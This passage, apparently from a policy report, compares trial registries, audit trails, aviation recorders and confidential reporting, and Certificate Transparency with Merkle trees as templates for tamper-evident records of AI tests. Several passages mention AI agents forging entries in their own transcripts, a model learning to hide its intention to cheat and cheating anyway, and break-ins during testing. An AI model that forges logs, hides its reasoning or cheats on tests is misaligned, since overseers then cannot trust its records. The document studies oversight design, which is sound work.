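A registry is better at exposing missing results. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the entire registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019 and used software to identify which trials were required to report results. They excluded trials that had permission to delay reporting and trials whose status was unclear.

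By September 16, 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report results. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and at any time for 2,686 (64%), but had submitted none for the other 1,523. On-time reporting had stopped improving in mid-2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

Failure to report seems to have more than one cause. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, which suggests that small organisations lack experience or staff. Companies reported on time more often than universities and hospitals, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. That would fit with some companies deliberately withholding bad results, though the registry can't prove it because it doesn't contain the missing results.

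DeVito and colleagues could identify every late trial without help from any sponsor, because the sponsors had entered their own completion dates and the law holds them to those dates even if they are wrong. The strongest argument for registries is that they let outsiders find what is missing. Auditors of AI tests usually have no such list to check against.

Newer figures are only slightly better. According to FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials very probably required to report results have none on the registry. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 was 36%, but FDA chose its trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. On March 30, 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

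Its record of punishment is much thinner. The list of notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page had eight entries by July 2026, the first from April 2021, and showed no fines. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) describes enforcement as sporadic. A sponsor therefore faces a theoretical fine of $5.5 million a year but almost no chance of having to pay it. The law firm adds that companies must certify that they have complied when they file certain applications to market a product. This requirement may put more pressure on them than the fines, because it applies when they want something from FDA.

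Trials with no results in a registry may have reported them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. More worryingly, the researchers had registered only 64% of the trials in advance. If they registered the rest late, they may already have known how the trials were going.

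The effect of a reporting law also depends on which trials it covers. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in the US registry in October 2020. Only four of those clearly fell under the US law, and no British or European law required the others to post results there. The true number under US law was probably higher. The paper notes that a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty to post results also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, and the tracking software did not yet reflect the ruling.

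### The audit trail behind the data

A registry entry holds a trial's plan and some summary results. Those results are calculated from thousands of individual records that clinic staff type in, such as a patient's blood pressure on a given day. Anyone who could change those records undetected could produce a false result that still matched the registered plan.

FDA addressed this in 1997 with a rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 150 and later changes it to 130, the software must automatically record the date and time of both actions, and the new value must not obscure the old one. The rule also limits who can use the system and requires electronic signatures to show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or review. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the data it describes, and let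 FDA read and copy it.

The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), goes further. Regulators and drug companies agreed this latest version in January 2025, and it has applied in the European Union since that July. It calls for logs of who has which permissions and, where appropriate, the reason for each change. Staff must not switch off the audit trail. They may alter it only in rare cases, such as removing a patient's name included by mistake, and must log and justify any alteration. Times must be unambiguous, which matters when clinics in several time zones feed one database. The OpenAI transcripts that METR had trouble with lacked times for individual actions, which would have counted as a basic failure in a drug trial.

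E6(R3) also says that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then make changes that nobody would detect. The doctor who runs the trial at a hospital keeps access to that hospital's data, and the patients' medical files stay there, so an inspector can compare a patient's file with the sponsor's database. This check probably protects the data better than anything in the software. AI developers usually have no equivalent of the hospital. The developer runs the model, the test and the database, and the closest thing to an independent file is a record that an outside partner or a victim happens to have kept.

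In the United States, a company must keep its trial records for two years after the FDA approves the drug, or for two years after it ends the investigation and notifies the FDA. Because the two years start at one of these events, however old the record is, the company must still have its records of early trials when the drug goes on sale. European law requires the main trial file to be kept for 25 years after the trial ends.

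None of this requires cryptography, and such an audit trail is only as trustworthy as the people who administer the database. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a stronger, cryptographic record for AI systems in clinical trials and similar settings. For each event, such as assigning a patient to a treatment, the software hashes the inputs, outputs and settings. It puts the hashes into a small, fixed-size record, signs the record and links it to the previous one. The fixed size helps protect privacy, because a large log entry can reveal that it contains, say, a medical scan.

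Kao proves that nobody can pass off one event as another without breaking the hash function or forging a signature. But Kao assumes that the forger doesn't have the signing key, and the company that keeps the log normally does. This design therefore also needs an outsider to hold a copy of the latest hash.

Registries and audit trails expose different problems. Doctors would not have known about GSK's unpublished studies even if the studies had perfect audit trails, with every blood test and correction recorded, but a registry would have revealed them. If a clinic changed a patient's score to improve the result, the registry would show no sign of it, but an inspector could find the old score in the audit trail. To detect a value that was false from the start, the inspector would still need the patient's own file.

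The old values kept in audit trails and the outcomes archived in trial registries are useful only if somebody checks them. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The archived outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov had little effect until Goldacre's team read them.

### Applying the model to AI tests

The most obvious difference is scale. After almost 20 years, ClinicalTrials.gov had 316,342 entries from around the world in September 2019. Anthropic's second search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts at one company. Nobody could register each of those by hand, and there would be little point, because a run is closer to a single patient's visit than to a trial. It would be more sensible to register each evaluation, with its model, set-up, planned number of runs and danger threshold, and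 an automatic log could record the runs. Even then, software would have to write most of the entries, because developers repeat many evaluations on each new version of a model during training.

A deeper problem is that AI tests are much faster and cheaper to run than drug trials. A large drug trial takes years, needs approval from an ethics board before it begins, and is known to hospitals, doctors and patients. A company would find it hard to run one secretly, look at the result and then register the same trial as new. An AI developer can run an evaluation overnight, see the score, adjust the prompt or the threshold and register the plan the next morning. The registry would show an accurate date and a plan that came before the official run, but not the earlier run. Pre-registration of AI tests therefore needs independent evidence of what the developer had already run, such as a log of all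 use of the model inside the company.

Exemptions would also be easier to abuse than in drug trials. Drug law can exempt phase 1 trials because a trial's phase is fairly clear before it starts. AI developers would need a similar exemption for debugging, since the first attempts at a new test often fail because of problems like a broken grader. But a developer could relabel a worrying evaluation as debugging after seeing the score. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the label before the run, and the log should keep exempt runs even if nobody has to publish them.

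A one-year deadline for results would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic followed Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 within months, so results published a year later would describe a model that few people still used. Results would have to be due at or before release, with a short extension for tests still running.

One kind of AI test, the human uplift study, resembles a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to do a task with or without access to an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do. These studies require recruiting people, take time, and are few enough to register one by one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides 33 guidelines for them, adapted from practices in medicine and other fields.

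Existing trial standards fit AI trials imperfectly because they mostly assume that the treatment, like a pill, will not change during the trial. A developer may update its model halfway through, and people in the comparison group may use another chatbot on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends fixing the model version and monitoring who actually uses AI. Outsiders often can't obtain the model afterwards, so repeating the work depends on saved prompts, logs and settings, and a registry entry that gave only a product name would be almost no help.

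Medical editors could enforce registration because researchers needed to publish in their journals. AI developers publish safety results on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. The closest medical equivalent is the certificate that companies file with some marketing applications, just before they can start selling. An AI registry would probably need a similar check at release, by someone who can compare the planned tests with the results and ask about any missing results.

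## Flight recorders and confidential safety reports in aviation

Clinical trial registries depend on researchers to write down their plans, whereas flight recorders on airliners automatically store data from every flight, including the great majority on which nothing goes wrong. Aviation also has confidential reporting systems that let pilots and other staff describe mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. People who want better records of AI behaviour often point to the recorders and the reporting systems, but both have well-documented weaknesses.

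### What the recorders store

An airliner carries two "black boxes", which are orange so that searchers can spot them. The *flight data recorder* stores measurements from the aircraft, such as its altitude, airspeed and heading. The *cockpit voice recorder* stores the pilots' conversation and radio calls. It also picks up engine noise, alarms and the clicks of switches. According to the US aviation regulator's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (FAA, 2026), investigators use these sounds to work out things like engine speed and when a particular event happened. The voice recording can also help explain why the crew acted as they did.

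Regulators decide what the data recorder must capture. The first US requirement, in 1958, covered five measurements, and airliners today must record at least 88, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. The regulation in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists them, so an airline can't omit those it considers unimportant. FAA rules also set how accurate each measurement must be and how often the recorder must take it. The recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of data. It must also run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, so recording doesn't depend on anyone on board noticing a problem or pressing a button.

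A flight recorder's memory sits inside a casing built to survive a crash. In the standard tests, it has to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and a month in seawater.

Both recorders have limited memory, so they continuously replace the oldest data with the newest. The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it loses power or someone pulls its circuit breaker. A bad crash cuts the power, which stops the recorder and saves the last stretch of sound. After a near miss (an event that could have become serious but did not), the aircraft lands safely with its power on, and the recorder records over the evidence while the aircraft sits at the gate. The design therefore protects evidence of crashes much better than evidence of near misses.

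A legal duty is supposed to fill this gap. Under 49 CFR 830.10 (eCFR, *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*), the operator of an aircraft in an accident or reportable incident must preserve the wreckage and all records about the flight, the aircraft's maintenance and the crew, including the recorders. The duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage, and anyone who must move it should first sketch or photograph it where possible. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memos about the event until the NTSB allows it to discard them.

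### The lost audio from flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of its side. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The cabin lost pressure immediately. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

The data recorder had kept 68.25 hours of data, far more than the required 25, but the voice recorder had kept nothing useful. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug came off at about 5:12 p.m., but the surviving audio began at 6:31 p.m., more than an hour after landing. The recorder held two hours of audio, so it must have kept running until about 8:30 p.m. The airline had more than an hour and a half on the ground, until about 7:12 p.m., when it could have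 saved the sound of the blowout by pulling the recorder's circuit breaker.

Alaska Airlines' manual already required pilots to pull the breaker as soon as possible after an accident. The pilots forgot, which is understandable given that they had just landed an aircraft with a hole in it, and maintenance staff arrived too late to do it for them. The airline has since given dispatchers, maintenance controllers and other ground staff a share of the responsibility, and the NTSB thinks this would probably have saved the audio.

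The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the aircraft's internal phone and failed. Because of the loss, the NTSB could not determine whether the noise or something else was the reason, so it could not tell whether the remedy was better equipment, a different procedure or more training.

Other records made up for some of what was missing. The aircraft carried a *quick access recorder*, which airlines use for their own monitoring and the law doesn't require. It held data for the accident flight and the eight before it, and recorded more about cabin pressure than the official recorder did. Boeing engineers used its data to estimate the forces on the plug and help explain how it could have stayed in place for so many flights before coming off. The computers controlling cabin pressure also stored fault codes, which suggested that a failing microchip had caused a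 pressure warning light to come on during four earlier flights. NTSB found no evidence connecting the light to the plug's movement.

### The record nobody wrote

The NTSB also investigated why the plug came off. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards. The bolt holes showed none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore free, so the NTSB concluded that the bolts had been missing before the aircraft reached Alaska Airlines.

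The bolts disappeared at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Workers had found five faulty rivets beside the plug and had to open the plug to replace the rivets. Boeing's procedures required a *removal record* before anyone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record lists the steps for putting the part back and the inspections needed afterwards. Boeing's shared work log contained the reminder "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first," but nobody wrote one. Someone opened the plug on September 18, and someone closed it the next day without the bolts. Because there was no removal record, nobody inspected the closed plug, and workers then covered it with insulation and a wall panel.

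The NTSB found that the paperwork had never existed, so tamper-evidence would not have helped. Early news coverage often described it as missing, which could suggest that Boeing had lost or destroyed it. A rule that blocked installation of the wall panel until the system held a removal record might have helped, but only if the system already showed that the plug was open.

Investigators reconstructed much of what happened from records made for other purposes. The shared log showed when managers had discussed opening the plug, and badge records showed who had logged in at the aircraft. The best evidence was a photo that a worker had sent with a text message about refitting the interior. It showed the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible locations. Security cameras might have shown who closed the plug, but Boeing kept the video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than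 three months later. None of the door staff NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug.

The same records also contain a false entry, which a second observer caught. On September 6, a mechanic working for Spirit AeroSystems, Boeing's supplier, recorded that he had replaced the faulty rivets. Boeing's quality staff looked the same day and wrote that someone had "just painted over" them. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Yet at the final sign-off two weeks later, the inspector checked only that each step listed for the rivets had a signature, and did not look at the aircraft.

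Boeing's staff often followed the rule. The NTSB found 62 documented cases of someone opening or removing these plugs during production since 2018. But the instructions for removal records ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than requirements. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years, and workers kept removing parts without filling in the form. Some records will never be made if they depend on a busy person recognising that an exception to an exception applies. AI developers who ask their staff to file anomaly reports should probably expect some reports to go unfiled too.

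### From two hours to 25

The first compulsory cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes of audio. The US requirement later rose to two hours. Memory is cheap, so engineers could have extended the recording time much further long ago. The NTSB recommended 25 hours in October 2018.

That recommendation came from a near miss in San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting, and descended to 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB lists 22 further investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that overwritten audio hampered, including that of flight 1282. Ten of them involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In many of these cases, the aircraft flew on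 to its next destination.

The United Nations' aviation body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), moved earlier. In 2016 it adopted a 25-hour standard for commercial aircraft weighing more than 27,000 kilograms and built after January 1, 2021. The European Union requires the same duration for aircraft above that weight and built after that date. In the United States, Congress passed a law in May 2024, four months after flight 1282, and FAA issued its own rule in February 2026. The US requirements now arrive in stages, which FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* sets out:

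| Aircraft | When they need a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of about 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 passenger seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Lighter new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By May 16, 2030 |

Including the lighter aircraft goes beyond the international standard. FAA did not add its own requirement to refit existing aircraft, partly because Congress had already required it for airliners and partly because of the cost. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one when a manufacturer installs it in a new aircraft, but replacing the recorders in all 23,273 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million in equipment alone. NTSB thought FAA had overestimated the number of aircraft. In any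 case, deciding how long to keep data before building a system is much cheaper than changing the system later, and AI developers can still do this.

A longer recording loop can still overwrite the audio before investigators secure it. The NTSB learned of the San Francisco event 46 hours after it happened. Even a 25-hour recorder would have kept the audio only if the aircraft had been switched off for at least 21 of those hours, or if someone had pulled the recorder's circuit breaker.

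The US has been much slower to require that last step. In 2002 NTSB asked FAA to make airlines add it to their checklists, but FAA issued advice instead the next year. NTSB again asked for a requirement in its report on flight 1282. In July 2026 FAA issued another alert. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) describes it as advising crews and maintenance teams to cut the recorder's power after a reportable event. FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) states that following the alert is voluntary.

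### Who may use the recordings

Pilots accepted cockpit voice recorders partly because the law limits how others can use the recordings. In the United States, the NTSB may not release cockpit recordings to the public, but it publishes transcripts of the parts that bear on the accident. A court can order access to a recording if the parties cannot get a fair trial without it, but the judge has to restrict who hears it. The FAA can't use a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence.

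Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigations. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Countries must also keep cockpit recordings and witness statements from being used for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Prosecutors and courts, who run separate proceedings, may obtain the material under this exception. Countries can also notify ICAO that their own law differs.

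The NTSB's independence matters at least as much as the recorders. The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines and can't order changes, so it has little reason to protect the industry or the FAA. Its report on flight 1282 blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's weak inspections as a contributing cause, which the FAA would have had to conclude about itself if it had run the investigation.

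Manufacturers and airlines take part in NTSB investigations because they know the aircraft best. In return, they agree not to release information without permission. In June 2024, a Boeing executive told reporters that the company knew which crew had closed the door plug. NTSB had not approved the disclosure, and two days later it cut off Boeing's access to new investigative information. At NTSB's hearing that August, the executive agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it. Boeing had given the public a confident answer based on an incomplete record, and an outside body could correct it.

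Longer recordings reopened the argument about privacy, an issue raised in 37 of the 114 submissions that the FAA received on its rule. Pilots' unions worried that recordings could leak, that employers would misread casual conversation, and that prosecutors in some countries were already using cockpit audio despite Annex 13. A 25-hour recorder also captures earlier flights that have nothing to do with the event. Some commenters thought that crews would speak less freely, which is dangerous because a junior pilot has to be willing to correct a senior one.

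FAA replied that it cannot use the audio for penalties and that nobody had reported the agency leaking a recording. This answers only part of the objection, because FAA returns the recorder to its owner after an investigation and cannot control what the airline then does with it. The airline, as their employer, was one of the parties pilots worried about most.

AI developers face a similar problem with a model's written reasoning. Like the voice recording, it can help explain an action, but either record can lose its value if the person or system being recorded has a reason to hide something. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often cheated anyway.

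### Reporting mistakes in confidence

Recorders help little with a hazard that nobody has thought to investigate. On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

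The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began.

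The reporter describes the event and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing. They remove names, airlines and other identifying details before adding the report to the public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

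Reporters also get limited immunity. FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of the following apply:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified
- FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event, or of learning about the violation.

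The protection covers the report and anything the FAA might learn from it. The FAA can still act on evidence from radar or another witness. The system excludes reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

These reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports on a problem is only a minimum for how often it occurred. Pilots have a strong incentive to report straying into restricted airspace, because radar has probably caught the mistake and the report offers protection. They have much less to gain from reporting that they felt dangerously tired but landed without incident. Publicity about a hazard can also lead to more reports even if the hazard hasn't changed. If reports of some failure double, investigators should look into it, but they can't conclude that flying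 has become more dangerous.

De-identification also makes reports harder to verify, because once NASA has returned the identification strip, an auditor can't go back to the reporter to check the account. An ASRS report is therefore a useful warning but weak evidence. A developer that wanted both warnings and evidence from an AI reporting system would need a confidential channel for people and a separate, full technical record of the run.

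### Candour and accountability

The main argument for protecting reports is that the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it. If reporting it leads to punishment, it makes sense to stay quiet, and nobody else is warned. Similarly, a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write a candid internal memo about a hazard, because it may later become key evidence in a lawsuit.

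The FAA has accepted this argument for decades. Its Aviation Safety Action Program covers reports that employees make through their companies. In an order renewing the programme's protections, the FAA (2023) found that they had eased companies' fears that disclosed information would be used for purposes other than safety. In October 2026, the FAA extended similar protection to information that companies share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. This information will generally be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, potentially forever, though the FAA may publish anonymised findings (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

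The evidence for the chilling effect is reasonable but not very strong. Pilots distrusted FAA's own programme, and NASA's has attracted a very large number of reports. But FAA was judging its own policy when it made its finding about its later programme, and nobody has run an experiment that protects some airlines' reports and leaves others exposed. It's also unclear how much of the reporting is due to the promise of confidentiality and how much to the immunity.

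Critics also have a good case, because passengers bear the risk and secrecy can keep them from learning about hazards that the industry and the regulator have discussed for years. Candid reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing's instructions for removing parts came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases, nine of which Boeing had voluntarily disclosed to the FAA. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problem continued, and the door plug came off. Boeing employees had raised the same issue through the company's internal reporting system.

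Supporters of protection can reply that the exclusions stop people from using it to get away with misconduct. The October 2026 order does not cover crimes, deliberate falsification, recklessness or substance abuse. FAA (2014) had set similar exclusions for two programmes that take reports from air traffic controllers and technicians. A company therefore can't make a fraud secret by reporting it. But someone still has to decide whether an exclusion applies to a given report, and outsiders can't easily check that decision if they aren't allowed to read the report.

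ASRS mainly protects individuals, who could lose their livelihood over an honest mistake and who gain little from the risk. The case for protecting a company that profits from moving quickly is weaker. Airlines must carry flight recorders even though they remain liable to injured passengers. Liability can discourage people from volunteering information, but it has much less effect on a recorder that the law requires to be running. This suggests making the basic technical record compulsory and reserving confidentiality for what people add to it, such as doubts, reports of near misses and admissions of error.

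### Black boxes for AI

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record the machine's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. If a care robot knocked someone over, investigators could then see whether it had failed to detect the person or had detected them and chosen the wrong movement. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues followed in 2022 with a draft open standard for social robots, which covers timestamped records of sensor readings, motor commands and control decisions.

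*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from safety engineering to language models that act through tools. It argues that public incident databases leave out the information investigators most need, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. It recommends that developers and the businesses that use their models keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent could use, and make them available to investigators on request.

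AI developers already store some of this information, and a test transcript often contains more about a model's reasoning than a voice recorder captures about a pilot's. But developers have no fixed list of parameters to record. OpenAI's transcripts did not include times for individual actions, whereas investigators can expect an airline's flight data to include altitude. A comparable list for AI tests could include the exact model version, the time of every action, every network connection and every change to the safeguards. A developer could record most of this automatically.

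The retention period would have to be much longer than 25 hours. A crash is obvious immediately, but Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August. A recording loop should last longer than it usually takes to notice that something went wrong, and for AI tests the evidence so far suggests many months at least.

Aviation's division of responsibilities is harder to copy than its recorders. In the case of flight 1282, Alaska Airlines operated the aircraft, Boeing built it, L3Harris made the recorder, the FAA set the rules and the NTSB investigated. An AI developer typically builds the model, runs the test, owns the storage and investigates any incident itself. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to read its transcripts, whereas the NTSB can investigate without an invitation, and an airline that withheld its records would be breaking the law. Even with an excellent recorder, an AI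 developer could still be the only one able to decide what it covers, how long the data are kept and who can see them.

A pilot can switch off a flight recorder but can't type a false altitude into it, because the reading comes from a sensor. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, forged entries in their own transcripts. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to an aircraft sensor would be a log from the network or the host computer.

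Confidential reporting may be easier to transfer to AI, since it needs a trusted organisation more than new technology. Laws in the European Union, New York and California set deadlines for companies to report serious AI incidents, whereas ASRS lets an individual report a near miss without asking an employer. If AI had a similar reporting body, an OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in May could have described it to that body, and staff at other companies might have checked their own tests before July. The body would need to have technical expertise and lack the power to punish, as NASA does in aviation.

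Keeping reporters anonymous would also be harder in an AI version of ASRS. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and an airline usually hides who filed a report. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a description of an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the team. The AI version might have to delay its public summaries or combine several reports, and either would make the warnings less useful.

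## Certificate Transparency and the cryptography of append-only logs

Anyone who relies on ClinicalTrials.gov has to trust the library that runs it. Web browsers depend on Certificate Transparency, a different kind of record that lets outsiders check the record keeper's work using less than a kilobyte of data. Engineers designed it after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011. Several groups now want to use the same methods for records of AI behaviour.

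### The forged Google certificate

Before a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks the site's *certificate*, a signed file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files, and every browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. In 2011, any of these authorities could sign a certificate for any website, and the website's owner had no reliable way to find out.

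DigiNotar was one of these authorities. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on July 1, and issued the first forged certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, DigiNotar found 128 forged certificates that day, 129 more the next day and 75 more by July 27. By the end of the month, DigiNotar thought it had contained the problem.

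DigiNotar had missed a certificate that worked for all of Google's sites. Someone used it for weeks to intercept people's connections to Google, until its contents appeared publicly on August 28. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims can only be roughly estimated from this count, because several people can share an address.

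Nobody could establish what else the intruder had forged. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of the records. Investigators could still treat a suspicious entry as a clue, but they could not conclude from a lack of such entries that nothing had been forged. They identified 531 forged certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder could also have copied the serial numbers and dates of genuine certificates, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September.

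### What Certificate Transparency requires

The remedy that Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed was to put every certificate in a log that anyone can read. All three worked at Google. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the design as RFC 6962. It gives each participant a job:

- The issuer sends a signed draft of the certificate to one or more logs. The draft is binding, so signing a wrong draft counts as seriously as issuing a wrong certificate.
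- The log's operator checks that the draft comes from a known authority and immediately returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, in practice 24 hours. The operator must let anyone download the entries.
- Monitors download every new entry, check the log's arithmetic and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request. Anyone can run a monitor.
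- The browser rejects any certificate that arrives without a valid timestamp.

A browser can infer from a valid timestamp only that the website's owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to spot a forgery, because the log's operator doesn't judge whether a certificate is genuine. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft redesign of the system, mentions that browser makers often require timestamps from at least two logs.

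Google's Chrome browser has applied the rule to all new certificates since the end of April 2018, and Apple followed that October. If browsers had enforced it in 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to either publish the Google certificate where Google could see it or hold a certificate that browsers refused.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. If ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the hash of entry n is

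hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n)

If someone changes entry 3, h₃ changes, which changes h₄ and every later hash. The last hash, which is only 32 bytes long, therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Kao proves this by working backwards. Suppose two different histories end in the same hash. Starting from the end, an auditor can step back to the first point where the data going into the hash differ. At that point, two different inputs have produced the same output, which a good hash function makes practically impossible to arrange. (If one history is longer than the other, the argument also assumes that nobody can find an entry whose hash is all zeros, the value from which Kao's chain starts.)

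The keeper of a hash chain can still rewrite it. For example, they can change entry 3 and recalculate every later hash to produce a valid new chain. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds. Others can detect the rewrite only if one of them already holds the old final hash.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a way to give that job to outsiders. A customer sends a hash to a timestamping service, which never sees the document. The service could still help a dishonest customer backdate a document, so Haber and Stornetta proposed two protections. In one, the service links each timestamp to earlier ones, so a backdated timestamp would have to fit between timestamps that other customers already hold. In the other, the document's hash determines which people must sign the time, so the customer can't pick friendly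 signers. Surety, a company they founded, has published a weekly hash in *The New York Times* since 1995, and changing that record would require altering the copies in libraries.

RFC 3161, a 2001 timestamping standard, is simpler. The customer sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The process is cheap and easy to automate, but it depends on the authority's honesty and the security of its signing key.

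A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not what happened afterwards. Manifund's *PRML* describes a small project that applies this to AI tests. Before a test, the tester writes nine fields, including the pass mark, into a file, hashes it and gets an RFC 3161 timestamp. According to the project's page on PyPI, a site for sharing software, the timestamp doesn't show that the test came later or that the reported result is true. A tester could partly address this by putting the finished timestamp into the test's input. Nobody could have known its value earlier, so a transcript containing it must be newer than the plan, although the tester could still have run the same test earlier without it.

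Timestamps also need maintenance if a record has to last for decades. Researchers published the first collision for SHA-1, once a standard hash function, in 2017. Anyone relying on SHA-1 timestamps had to hash the records again with a stronger function and get new timestamps before forgeries became practical.

### A Merkle tree with eight records

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that one early entry belongs to a chain, the keeper has to supply data for every entry after it. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach calculated in 2009 that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. According to Zhang's *Right to History* (2026), their alternative needed about 3 kilobytes. It used a *Merkle tree*, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s.

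Suppose a developer has eight transcripts. It hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs together until one value, the *root*, is left.

```
                      root
              /                  \
         h1234                    h5678
        /     \                  /     \
     h12       h34            h56       h78
    /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
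```

The developer gives an auditor the root on the day of the tests. A year later, the auditor receives transcript 3 and wants to know whether it is one of the original eight. The developer supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Hash transcript 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
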